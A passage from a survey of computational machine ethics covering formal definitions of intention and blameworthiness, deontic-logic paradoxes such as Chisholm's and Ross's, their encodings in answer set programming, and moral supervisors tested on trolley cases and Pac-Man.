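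The program derives the verdict from non-moral facts, which the 2007 programs did not do for intentional killing. But the programmer has to supply the probabilities, and a small change in them can reverse a verdict near the threshold. The evidence also bears only on whether the defendant shoved the man on purpose, not on whether he did so to save the five or because he wanted the man dead.

### Intending an action and intending an outcome

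*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines both kinds of intention. It assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how much they value its possible outcomes. A person intended an *action* if she had an alternative and the action was, in her own judgment, at least as good as anything else she could have done. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis would have preferred not to hit a pedestrian, so he did not intend to run the man over.

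For an *outcome*, the definition depends on what would have removed the person's reason for acting. She intended to affect a set of her action's outcomes if guaranteeing them, even if she did something else, would have made the alternative at least as good for her, and no smaller set would have been enough. In another example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he gains only from Rufus's death, he intends only that death. If he gains equally from both deaths, he intends both, because guaranteeing one would not stop him but guaranteeing both would.

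This definition distinguishes Vera from Walter without mentioning aims. Suppose Walter cares only about his enemy's death. If the man were going to die anyway, Walter would have no reason to throw the switch, so he intends the death. Vera would still throw it, because a death from some other cause would not stop the trolley.

The definition also handles the allergic dinner guest correctly, which the rule about trying again did not. Suppose the man passing the nuts values his enemy's death at 100 and his politeness at 1. If only the death were guaranteed whatever he did, refusing would still be worse than passing the tray, because it would be rude. Refusing would also be worse if only his politeness were guaranteed. It would be as good if both were guaranteed, so the death is part of what he intends.

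A logic program can make these comparisons, since they need only interventions, arithmetic and a search for the smallest set. But the programmer has to supply the utilities, and two other choices affect the result.

The choice of conditions matters, as it did for closeness. If the Loop program has separate conditions for hitting the man and for his death, Vera intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single condition covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a single condition is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

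The programmer also chooses which alternatives an action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

### Intention and blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately. To find how far somebody is to blame for a harm, they take the probability of the harm given what she did and subtract its probability given an alternative. They reduce the result if the alternative would have required a greater sacrifice from her, and use whichever alternative gives the highest figure. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it would reduce only the sixth person's risk, to 0.2. Somebody who could have pulled it without any sacrifice, and didn't,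 has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the others. If pulling the lever would have killed her, the figure for the sixth death could fall close to 0. The programmer chooses a number N that determines how fast the figure falls as the sacrifice grows.

This formula does not include intention, so Hank is fully to blame for the death in Bystander even though he did not intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard causation, blameworthiness and intention as ingredients of moral responsibility, but give no rule for combining them. A rule seems necessary, because the ingredients can conflict. In one example, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith and did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could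 be that certain in real life, but it is still close to the gangster's excuse that somebody else would have done it.

Blame and intention also depend on different beliefs. What Louis intended depends on what he believed. But a drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is safe, and a doctor may think a drug is harmless because he never read the warning. For blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the doctor should have had. A program would need a second set of beliefs for this, and what the doctor should have read depends on his duties.

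### Later definitions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that the 2018 definition gets wrong. An algorithm picks videos to keep somebody watching. Occasionally the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but has nothing to do with its choice of video. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the viewer to fall asleep with the app running and does not intend the ordinary watching that it causes. Ward and colleagues' definition guarantees an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent wanted to bring it about. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only what its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

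The agent's own model can also represent mistaken identity. Louis's model has one node for his uncle and another for the pedestrian, while an accurate model has a single node for both. A logic programmer could do the same with two programs, one for the world and one for what Louis believes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts the 2018 definition to several agents but assumes that they all know how the game works, so it cannot represent a case like that of Oedipus.

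All these definitions concern outcomes that the agent wants, but lawyers also recognize indirect intent. Ward and colleagues list Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent. Ashton considers somebody who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it, and who doesn't want to kill the passengers. He wants this to count as indirectly intended murder. A rule that people intend whatever they are sure will result from their actions would cover this case, but it would also count the tactical bomber as intending the deaths he foresees.

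Researchers have not settled on a definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and quotes a well-known textbook that describes the attempt to define it as "the road to hell". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment". That definition builds on the same ideas from Bratman that Kamm borrowed, and it suits plans that last for weeks better than a single act such as pulling a switch.

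### Where the evidence comes from

In the programs described so far, the intention came from a stated aim, a stated duty, a list of utilities or a set of probabilities. Ward and colleagues propose inferring it from behaviour instead. On their account, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program's character, the character ignored it and ran on to the end. The program therefore had not intended to collect the coin, although someone watching the original game would have thought it had.

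They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user described a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. According to the test, the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it, the model refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, which is harder to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the example resembles that of Louis and the pedestrian. Or the name may have led the model to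 give more weight to avoiding harm. The user's statement both guaranteed the outcome and gave the model new information, and the test cannot show which of these changed its behaviour.

One way to learn what an agent intends is to ask. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that this relies on an honest answer, and conclude that nobody can verify compliance with double effect in a system whose intentions are hidden. Courts have the same difficulty with human defendants. A court cannot rerun the past with the outcome guaranteed, and if it asks Walter whether he would have thrown the switch had his enemy already been dead, he has every reason to lie. Better evidence is that Vera ran to pull the man off the track while Walter stood and watched. The jury program could weigh this along with the slippery bridge if somebody could estimate how much more often people stand and watch when they want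 a man to die than when they are too frightened to move.

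## Duty, permission and what follows when a duty is broken

A doctor who harms a patient because he never read a drug's warning is to blame only if he ought to have read it. Deontic logic studies how statements about duties and permissions follow from one another. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the field its modern form in 1951. A single duty is easy to write down, as Ana's promise showed, but it is harder to write a program that works out what someone ought to do after breaking one.

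### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark system, standard deontic logic, adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. "OB p" means that it is obligatory that p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives three principles in addition to the ordinary ones:

- *OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q).* If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
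- *OB p → ¬OB ¬p.* If it ought to be that p, then it is false that it ought to be that not p. Duties therefore never conflict.
- *If p is a theorem, so is OB p.* Anything that logic alone can prove is obligatory. This is mostly a mathematical convenience.

The usual semantics uses possible worlds. For each world, at least one world is acceptable, and OB p is true in that world if p holds in all the worlds acceptable from it. The actual world need not be one of the acceptable ones, so a duty can exist even if nobody fulfils it.

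Under these principles, every logical consequence of a duty is also a duty. If "p → q" is a theorem, the third principle gives OB(p → q), and the first then leads from OB p to OB q. Suppose Ana ought to mail a letter. Mailing it logically implies mailing it or burning it. So she ought to mail it or burn it, and burning it would apparently fulfil that duty, a result known as Ross's paradox. By the same reasoning, if Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then Smith ought to have been robbed.

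Roderick Chisholm described a more serious problem in 1963:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 states a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only when another duty has been broken. In symbols, the four sentences are OB go, OB(go → tell), ¬go → OB ¬tell, and ¬go. Sentences 1 and 2 give OB tell, and sentences 3 and 4 give OB ¬tell. These two results contradict each other because duties never conflict, yet the story describes an ordinary lapse.

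Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, whereas in English none of the four sentences follows from the others. If OB applies to the whole conditional, OB(¬go → ¬tell) follows from OB go. If OB applies only to the consequent, go → OB tell follows from ¬go.

James Forrester found a version of the problem that does not depend on time, so it cannot be answered by saying that the duty expires once it is too late to fulfil it. In his version, nobody may kill, but anyone who does kill ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so by the reasoning behind Ross's paradox, a murderer ought to kill.

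People want to use deontic logic both to describe what would ideally happen and to work out what to do in the world as it is. Jaap Hage, quoted in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026), thinks it is hard for one logic to do both. For example, Jones would ideally tell his neighbours that he is coming, but since he is not going, he had better not tell them that.

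### Can a norm be true?

These puzzles treat duties as statements that can be true and can follow from other statements. But "keep your promises" seems to be something people obey or disobey, not something true or false. Inference seems to require truth, yet we routinely infer norms from other norms. For example, if Ana must keep her promises and has promised to meet Ben, it follows that she must meet him. The philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out this difficulty in the 1930s.

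A logic program can represent a norm as a conclusion or as an integrity constraint. The conclusion "owes(ana, ben, meet)" states that a norm applies to Ana, and this statement can be true or false even if the norm itself cannot. An integrity constraint is more like a command. The program never derives or refutes it, and each candidate solution either satisfies or violates it. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) write norms as constraints in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* and offer this as a way out of Jørgensen's dilemma.

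### Duties as constraints

Deontic logic traditionally distinguishes six notions, which can all be defined using the obligation operator OB. Gupta and colleagues translate them using the two kinds of negation in answer set programming (ASP). A negation in front of a proposition becomes strong negation, and a negation in front of the operator becomes default negation.

| It is ... that p | Deontic logic | As a condition in a rule | As a norm |
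|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory | OB p | p | false ← not p |
| permissible | ¬OB ¬p | not -p | false ← -p |
| impermissible | OB ¬p | -p | false ← not -p |
| omissible | ¬OB p | not p | – |
| optional | ¬OB p and ¬OB ¬p | not p, not -p | – |
| non-optional | OB p or OB ¬p | p or -p | – |

As a condition, "p is obligatory" looks the same as "p", which can cause mistakes. In one of their examples, anyone who is required to wear a protective suit must evacuate when the alarm goes off:

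```
false ← suit, alarm, not evacuate.
false ← hazardous_area, not suit.
```

A visitor who puts on a suit for a photograph, in a room where nobody needs one, must also evacuate, because the constraint depends on whether she is wearing the suit, not on whether she is required to wear it.

Broken duties are a bigger problem. If the program contains "false ← not go" and the fact that Jones does not go, it has no answer set, so it cannot tell us whether he should call his neighbours. Gupta and colleagues therefore write the duty to go as a rule that a breach can switch off:

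```
-go ← not go, not -go.
false ← go, not tell.
false ← -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

If the last line were missing and nothing else settled whether Jones goes, the top rule would yield "-go" only if "-go" were absent, so its conclusion would remove its own support. No answer set can contain such a loop, so something else has to supply "go". With the last line in place, "-go" has independent support, the top rule no longer applies, and the duty to go lapses. The third line then requires that Jones not tell his neighbours. This creates no contradiction because the program never concludes that he ought to tell them.

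This is a neat solution if Jones has already failed to go. To model the case where he is still deciding, we delete the last line and make going and telling abducible. Gupta and colleagues then find two acceptable worlds, one in which he goes and tells, and one in which he does neither. The program does not rank one above the other, so it allows Jones to stay at home as long as he doesn't call. Their program for Forrester's case likewise accepts both a world without a killing and a world with a gentle killing.

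A longer example avoids this by listing excuses. John has borrowed Smith's car and must return it by noon, but the duty lapses if he falls ill. If he is ill and returns the car at two o'clock, the program has an answer set recording that he failed to return it by noon. If he returns it at two because he lost track of time, the program has no answer set. The programmer therefore has to decide what cancels a duty. If any breach cancels it, breaking the duty carries no penalty, but if only an excuse does, the program cannot represent an unexcused breach.

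Choosing which excuses to write into a program is also a moral decision. In another of their programs, a debtor who has gambled away all his money no longer has to repay ten dollars that evening, because he can't, though the lender may not accept that as an excuse.

Gupta and colleagues say that people also drop a duty once they have violated it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly requires a conditional duty to be consistent with the facts. This makes sense for planning, since it is useless to tell Jones to go and help his neighbours when he can't. But he may owe them an apology because his duty to help did not lapse.

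### One constraint for two conditionals

"It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells" and "if Jones goes, he ought to tell" both become the rule "false ← go, not tell". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that one checks whether Jones goes in the acceptable worlds for the first sentence and in the actual world for the second. An answer set describes only one world, so the program cannot express the difference. Treating the two conditionals alike helps with Chisholm's case, where the contradiction came from giving them different forms.

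The difference can matter for blame, however. Suppose somebody has a child and neglects it. If the duty is "if you have a child, you ought to look after it", the neglect is wrong. If the duty is "it ought to be that, if you have a child, you look after it", only the combination of having a child and neglecting it is wrong, and not having the child would have been just as good a way to comply. The constraint "false ← child, not care" excludes the combination without indicating which part was at fault.

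A constraint also has no conclusion that other rules can use, so the program cannot, for example, derive that a parent has a duty of care and then use this to work out who may complain.

### Duties at a price

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, allow a solution to break a duty at a cost. All their programs share a common core. With longer names, and without two auxiliary predicates for what is possible and what happens, it is:

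```
obliged(X) or -obliged(X)     ← act(X).
forbidden(X) or -forbidden(X) ← act(X).
does(X) or -does(X)           ← act(X).
false ← obliged(X), forbidden(X).
false ← obliged(X), -does(X).
false ← forbidden(X), does(X).
:~ obliged(X).   [1:1]
:~ forbidden(X). [1:1]
```

The top three lines let the solver guess, for each act, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The constraints leave four possibilities: the act is obligatory and done, forbidden and not done, or neither, in which case the agent may do it or not. The symbol ":~" introduces a weak constraint, and the brackets give its penalty and then its priority level, with higher numbers taking priority. The last two lines put a small penalty on every duty and prohibition, so that none appears without a reason.

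To add a duty, the programmer puts a penalty at a higher level on answer sets that leave it out. Hatschka and colleagues distinguish six kinds:

| Kind of duty | Example | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Mail the letter | `:~ -obliged(a). [w:l]` |
| Conditional | Wear a suit if the event is formal | `:~ -obliged(a), condition. [w:l]` |
| Disjunction | Bring dessert or salad | `:~ -obliged(a), -obliged(b). [w:l]` |
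| Conjunction | Bring dessert and salad | `:~ not both. [w:l]` and `both ← obliged(a), obliged(b).` |
| With an exception | Eat with a fork, unless it is asparagus | `:~ -obliged(a), not exception. [1:2]` |
| Contrary-to-duty | If you do not go, apologize | `:~ -does(a), -obliged(b). [1:2]` |

For Ross's paradox, the best answer sets contain the duty to mail the letter but no duty to burn it. The program has no rule that turns a duty to do one thing into a duty to do that thing or another.

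Chisholm's case needs three weak constraints of these kinds:

```
:~ -obliged(go).                [1:2]
:~ does(go), -obliged(tell).    [1:2]
:~ -does(go), -forbidden(tell). [1:2]
```

| What Jones does | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 0 |
| Goes without telling | 1 |
| Stays at home and does not tell | 1 |
| Stays at home but says he is coming | 2 |

The best solution is for Jones to go and tell while he can still choose, and not to tell once it is settled that he won't go. Breaking both duties carries a higher penalty than breaking only the duty to go, whatever positive penalties the programmer chooses.

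The Fence case tests whether a program can distinguish a broken duty from an exception. There must be no fence around a cottage. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. Following the table, we can write:

```
:~ -forbidden(fence), not sea.            [1:2]
:~ does(fence), -obliged(white), not sea. [1:2]
```

Inland, the penalty is 0 for having no fence, 1 for a white fence and 2 for a brown one. By the sea, any fence is allowed without penalty, and no answer set requires it to be white. A white fence inland is still a breach, though a smaller one than a brown fence. Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating it as an exception too, because the duty to have no fence would then partly disappear.

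Gupta and colleagues' encoding does not distinguish an exception to a duty from a breach of it. In their programs, being served asparagus switches off the rule against eating with one's fingers, just as staying at home switches off Jones's duty to go. The programs therefore represent a guest who correctly picks up her asparagus in the same way as a man who lets his neighbours down.

Kjos-Hanssen found a flaw in a logic for contrary-to-duty obligations that José Carmo and Andrew Jones had been revising since 1997, and verified it with the proof checker Lean. Suppose that a student whose grade is A or B ought to get an A, and that one whose grade is C or D ought to get a C. In either case the student ought to get an A or a C, so this duty also holds when we know only that the grade is one of the four. The logic preserves the duty when an A becomes impossible, as long as the student can still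 fulfil it. A student who cannot get an A therefore ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

Weak constraints give the same result if we write only those two rules. A grade of B breaks the rule about A and B, which adds a penalty of 1, while a grade of C breaks neither rule. A programmer who notices the problem can fix it by adding a larger penalty for any grade below B, which makes B the best choice once an A is impossible. Adding a rule cannot repair Carmo and Jones's logic, because a conclusion it has already proved remains proved.

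### Keeping the broken duty on record

One constraint in the common core excludes any answer set in which an agent doesn't do an obligatory act. If Jones stays at home, the program therefore derives that he was *not* obliged to go, and adds a penalty. The total is right, but no answer set contains the statement that Jones ought to have gone and didn't.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, remove this difficulty. In their logic, a duty remains true when somebody breaks it, and each violation has a weight. The best decision has the lowest total weight. Duties apply only to single acts and never to combinations like "mail or burn", which blocks Ross's paradox. A logic program can do the same if we keep the third line of the common core, which chooses what Jones does, and replace the rest:

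```
obliged(go).
obliged(tell)   ← does(go).
forbidden(tell) ← -does(go).
violated(X) ← obliged(X), -does(X).
violated(X) ← forbidden(X), does(X).
:~ violated(X). [1:1]
```

The penalties are the same as in the table for Jones. But if he stays at home, the answer set now contains both "obliged(go)" and "violated(go)", so another rule can derive that he owes an apology. This seems to be the best of these encodings. The programmer still stipulates that Jones ought to go, unless the program can derive it from a more general rule, such as one about promises.

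Engesser and Ciabattoni also consider agents who lack information. A self-driving car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind (weight 1), and must not move right if there is a cyclist on that side (weight 2). An emergency vehicle is approaching, and the car has no information about cyclists. Moving right could violate the norm with weight 2, while staying violates the norm with weight 1, so the car should stay where it is. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving would have been better. They prove that the best decision given the car's beliefs is also the best given the facts if the norms depend only on what the car believes (for example, "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist") and its beliefs are true.

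### Pac-Man

Hatschka and colleagues tested their encoding on the video game Pac-Man, to which they added moral rules. Pac-Man scores points by eating pellets in a maze and dies if either of two ghosts touches him. After he eats one of the larger pellets, the ghosts are scared for a while and he can eat them for extra points. Under the added rules, a vegan Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, while a vegetarian one may eat the orange ghost, which counts as cheese, but not the blue one.

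A learning program trained on 250 games chose the moves. Before each move, an ASP program acting as a supervisor blocked the options that would break the rules. If every option would break them, it allowed the least bad one. The system was run on 1,000 games, and the results were compared with those of an earlier supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues, which used a logic of defeasible rules.

| Rules | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time |
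|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Earlier | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | ASP | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Earlier | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | ASP | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | ASP | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 s |

The vegan results are close, since half a percentage point is only five games in a thousand. The vegetarian results differ more. With the ASP supervisor, Pac-Man ate about one blue ghost per 1,000 games instead of ten, but he won fewer games. Hatschka and colleagues think this is probably because he now prefers losing to eating a ghost. The layout of the game can explain the few ghosts he still ate. For example, he may be trapped between two scared ghosts, or a ghost may reach a large pellet at the same moment as he does.

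The weak vegan must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The first duty has the highest priority. As expected, he ate mostly orange ghosts, and more of them than the strict vegan did. The duty to stop shows that the method can handle duties that arise from an earlier act, which simple filters on moves often cannot.

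The experiment also shows how much the programmer has to do. To encode "Do not eat the blue ghost", Hatschka and colleagues had to work out the positions from which a move could end with Pac-Man eating a ghost, and forbid those moves. They say that even simple duties can need many constraints. Duties to maintain a state are harder still. Keeping a child dry, for example, may require keeping her indoors when it is about to rain as well as not splashing her.

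*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on learning agents that follow symbolic norms, defines and studies another problem, norm avoidance, which is familiar from the law. A landlord who must repair every leak he knows about can avoid that duty, and save money, by never inspecting the pipes. A conditional weak constraint does not discourage this, because it adds no penalty while its condition is false.

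### Duties as goals

Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, use abduction to choose actions that satisfy a set of goals. Every goal is strict, so a duty that people can break has to include a worse alternative. For example, the rule against keeping library books too long becomes "nobody has an overdue book without being liable to a fine". A separate preference ordering ranks the solutions, and an act is obligatory if it occurs in every best one.

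For Jones, the goals are:

- he goes, or there is sanction 1;
- if he goes, he tells, or there is sanction 2;
- if he does not go, he does not tell, or there is sanction 3.

Solutions with fewer sanctions are better. In the best one, Jones goes and tells. If we remove "go" from the available actions, then in the best remaining solution Jones says nothing and incurs only sanction 1, marking that he broke a duty.

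Jones stays at home in every best solution that remains, so the definition of "obligatory" gives the strange result that he is obliged to stay at home. Kowalski and Satoh accept a similar consequence in Ross's case, where Ana mails the letter in every best solution, so "mail or burn" is obligatory. They reply that we should ask which actions satisfy the goals instead of which statements about duty follow from them, and burning the letter doesn't satisfy the goal of mailing it. That is a good answer for Ana, who has to decide what to do, but it is less useful to Jones's neighbours, who want to know whether he did what he ought to have done.

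The choice of sanction also needs care. If the goal is that nobody steals without being punished, the program cannot represent a thief who goes unpunished. Replacing "punished" with "liable to punishment" solves this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that liability may involve the idea that punishment is permissible. If so, the definition explains duty in terms of permission. Gupta and colleagues object to an older theory of this kind that some duties, such as kindness to strangers, seem to have no sanction. For these duties, the alternative to compliance has to be something vaguer, such as a worse state of affairs.

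### Not forbidden, or permitted

In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it. This is a *weak* permission, and it exists wherever no rule forbids the act. A *strong* permission requires somebody, or some rule, to grant it. The two kinds of negation express the difference:

```
may(X)        ← act(X), not forbidden(X).
-forbidden(X) ← granted(X).
```

Suppose a park has no rule about drones, and Ana flies one there. If the council then bans drones, her weak permission disappears and nothing conflicts with the ban. But if the council had granted her a licence, the program would derive both "forbidden" and "-forbidden", and would have no answer set. That may be a useful warning, since somebody has to decide whether the licence still counts. If it should override the ban, the programmer can write it as an exception. Kowalski and Satoh do this for a park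 that bans vehicles but admits authorized ones:

```
liable_to_fine ← vehicle, not exception.
exception      ← authorized.
```

Hatschka and colleagues likewise treat the permission to have a fence by the sea as an exception, and have no separate predicate for permission. Gupta and colleagues give permission its own constraint, "false ← -p", but it is too strong because it removes every world in which p is definitely false. If Ana has permission to fly her drone and the program contains the fact that she doesn't fly it, there is no answer set, even though permission should leave her free not to fly. People can also create strong permissions by consenting, which a later section covers.

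### Beyond duty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of returning a friend's car. You must return it by noon, and the least you can do is return it with as much charge as it had. Buying your friend dinner as well is what philosophers call supererogatory, meaning beyond the call of duty.

In standard deontic logic, buying dinner and handing over the keys with your left hand are both optional, because neither doing them nor not doing them is obligatory. An indifferent act is always optional, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* point out, but an optional act need not be indifferent. Gupta and colleagues encode most of the car example but leave out the dinner. They treat "the least one can do" as further duties that apply if the borrower returns the car.

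Programs that rank solutions have the opposite difficulty. If a programmer adds a small penalty for not buying dinner, to represent that buying it is better, then every best solution includes buying dinner, which makes it obligatory by Kowalski and Satoh's definition. Without the penalty, buying dinner is as morally neutral as using your left hand. If whatever is best is a duty, a single ranking cannot make an act both optional and better than its alternative.

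A program therefore needs to keep duties separate from other reasons for acting. With the predicates "obliged" and "forbidden" from the program that keeps broken duties on record, one could write:

```
beyond_duty(X) ← does(X), helps_others(X), costly(X),
                 not obliged(X), not forbidden(X).
```

This rule includes the dinner and excludes the left hand. Once the program has a list of duties and prohibitions, it derives the rest from facts about who benefits and who bears the burden. But the rule would also include a dinner that you buy only because you hope to borrow the car again next week. To exclude that dinner, the program would need facts about your motive.

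## Conflicting duties and exceptions

Standard deontic logic does not allow duties to conflict, but Ana's promise to Ben and her duty to help Carl plainly do. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of such conflicts. He thought we have several basic duties, none of which always wins, and called them *prima facie* duties. We should fulfil a prima facie duty unless a stronger one overrides it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, summarize his list:

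- *fidelity*: keep promises and agreements;
- *reparation*: make up for wrongs you have done;
- *gratitude*: return favours;
- *justice*: treat people as they deserve;
- *beneficence*: do as much good as you can;
- *nonmaleficence*: cause as little harm as you can;
- *self-improvement*: develop your own abilities.

Ross held that the duty not to harm is generally stronger than the duty to do good, which would explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Beyond that, he left conflicts to judgement. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people do whatever they like and then claim that the strongest duty supported it. A program also needs a rule for resolving conflicts, so researchers have tried filtering out forbidden acts and ranking the rest, learning a ranking from cases that experts have judged, and writing rules that can override one another.

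### Filter, then rank

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran their 2007 trolley programs in a system called ACORDA. Once the constraint against intentional killing has done its work, a preference rule compares the deaths in the answer sets that remain:

```
eliminate(die(N))  ← exists(saves_but_kills(K)), N > K.
eliminate(saves_but_kills(K)) ← exists(die(N)), N =< K.
```

The first line removes the option of doing nothing if it would lead to more deaths than the rescue. The last line removes the rescue if it would kill at least as many people as it saves, so the program recommends doing nothing when the numbers are equal.

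They matched the programs to a summary of people's judgements by the legal scholar John Mikhail:

| Case | What happens if the agent acts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley kills a man on a side track | Permitted |
| Footbridge | The agent shoves a man, whose body stops the trolley | Forbidden |
| Loop Track | A man on a looping side track stops the trolley | Forbidden |
| Man-in-front | A heavy object stops the trolley, which kills a man standing in front of it | Permitted |
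| Drop Man | A switch drops a man from a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | Forbidden |
| Collapse Bridge | A switch brings down a bridge with a man on it, and the bridge stops the trolley | Permitted |

Drop Man and Collapse Bridge test double effect better than Footbridge does. In both, the agent throws a switch and a man falls from a bridge without anyone touching him. The only important difference is whether the man or the bridge stops the trolley. Every program except Bystander's contains the same two lines, which count a killing as intentional if the thing that stopped the trolley was human. These lines are close to a general rule, but the programmers had to copy them into each program.

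Only a narrow majority in the survey by Hauser and colleagues permitted diverting the trolley onto the loop, so whether the program matches most people's judgment on Loop Track depends on which people are surveyed.

A variant of Footbridge shows a weakness in the preference rule. The program doesn't specify whether a man or a rock is next to Ian, so some answer sets contain the man and others the rock. In one answer set with the rock, Ian shoves it and nobody dies. The preference rule would then eliminate every answer set in which the five die, including the one in which Ian is next to the man and rightly does nothing, because it would compare what Ian does in one situation with what he could have done in another. For this variant, Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced it with a rule that removes only the answer sets in which a rock is available and Ian lets the five die.

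The filter also makes the duty not to kill intentionally stronger than Ross would. The constraint applies regardless of how many lives are at stake, so Ian may not shove the man even if a million people are on the track. Enough lives could outweigh a prima facie duty, so a programmer who wants to represent one needs a weak constraint instead.

### Intuition and deliberation

ACORDA is also designed to mirror the dual-process model of moral judgement, which has an automatic, emotional system and a slow, deliberate one. Experiments with trolley cases link the slow system to judgements that favour the greatest welfare, as in Bystander, and the automatic system to the refusal to use harm as a means, as in Footbridge. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira contrast this view, in which the two systems compete, with a collaborative one, in which emotion and reasoning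 about rules together produce the refusal, although people may not be aware of the reasoning.

They compare the integrity constraint to the automatic system and the preference rule to the slow one, on the grounds that the program must compute the consequences of each action before it can compare them. But it must also compute consequences before it can apply the constraint. To classify the shove as an intentional killing, it has to derive that the man lands on the track, that his body stops the trolley and that he dies. Comparing one death with five is then a small extra step. The constraint therefore needs nearly as much reasoning as the preference rule, so there is little basis for the claim that it models intuition.

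Nor do the two parts really compete, because the constraint always wins. Yet some people do permit the shove, and many of the others presumably feel some pull towards saving the five. A better model of the automatic system might be a crude test that looks only at the action:

```
alarm ← shove(X), human(X).
```

This rule does not depend on consequences. It applies in Footbridge but not in Drop Man, where the agent only throws a switch. It therefore predicts that people will be more willing to permit Drop Man, perhaps especially when they have to answer quickly. Experiments could disprove this prediction, whereas the ACORDA programs make no testable predictions about speed or hesitation.

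Saptawijaya and Pereira's second candidate for modeling intuition is *tabling*. A Prolog system with tabling stores the answers it has worked out and looks them up when the same question comes up again. A program that has already derived that diverting the trolley is permissible can reuse that answer without repeating the reasoning, provided the answer is consistent with the new situation. The program can also combine stored answers to old goals with fresh reasoning about a new one, and Saptawijaya and Pereira compare this combination to the collaborative view.

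Tabling makes a program faster, and it fits the idea that quick judgements follow a rule the person isn't thinking about. It seems a reasonable model of habit, as when a nurse no longer has to think about whether to tell patients the truth. But people react to Footbridge the first time they hear it, when they have no answer to look up. A stored answer is also always the one that deliberation gave earlier, so tabling cannot represent the conflict between gut feeling and considered view that the dual-process model was supposed to explain.

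### Learning a ranking from judged cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with JEREMY, a program named after Jeremy Bentham. It takes an estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, multiplies each estimate by a rough probability, and recommends the action with the highest total. They then turned to Ross's theory because adding up pleasure can justify killing one person to save five.

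The program MedEthEx learns how to settle conflicts among duties in one medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a healthcare worker has recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx uses three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. A user scores both options on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 for autonomy if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

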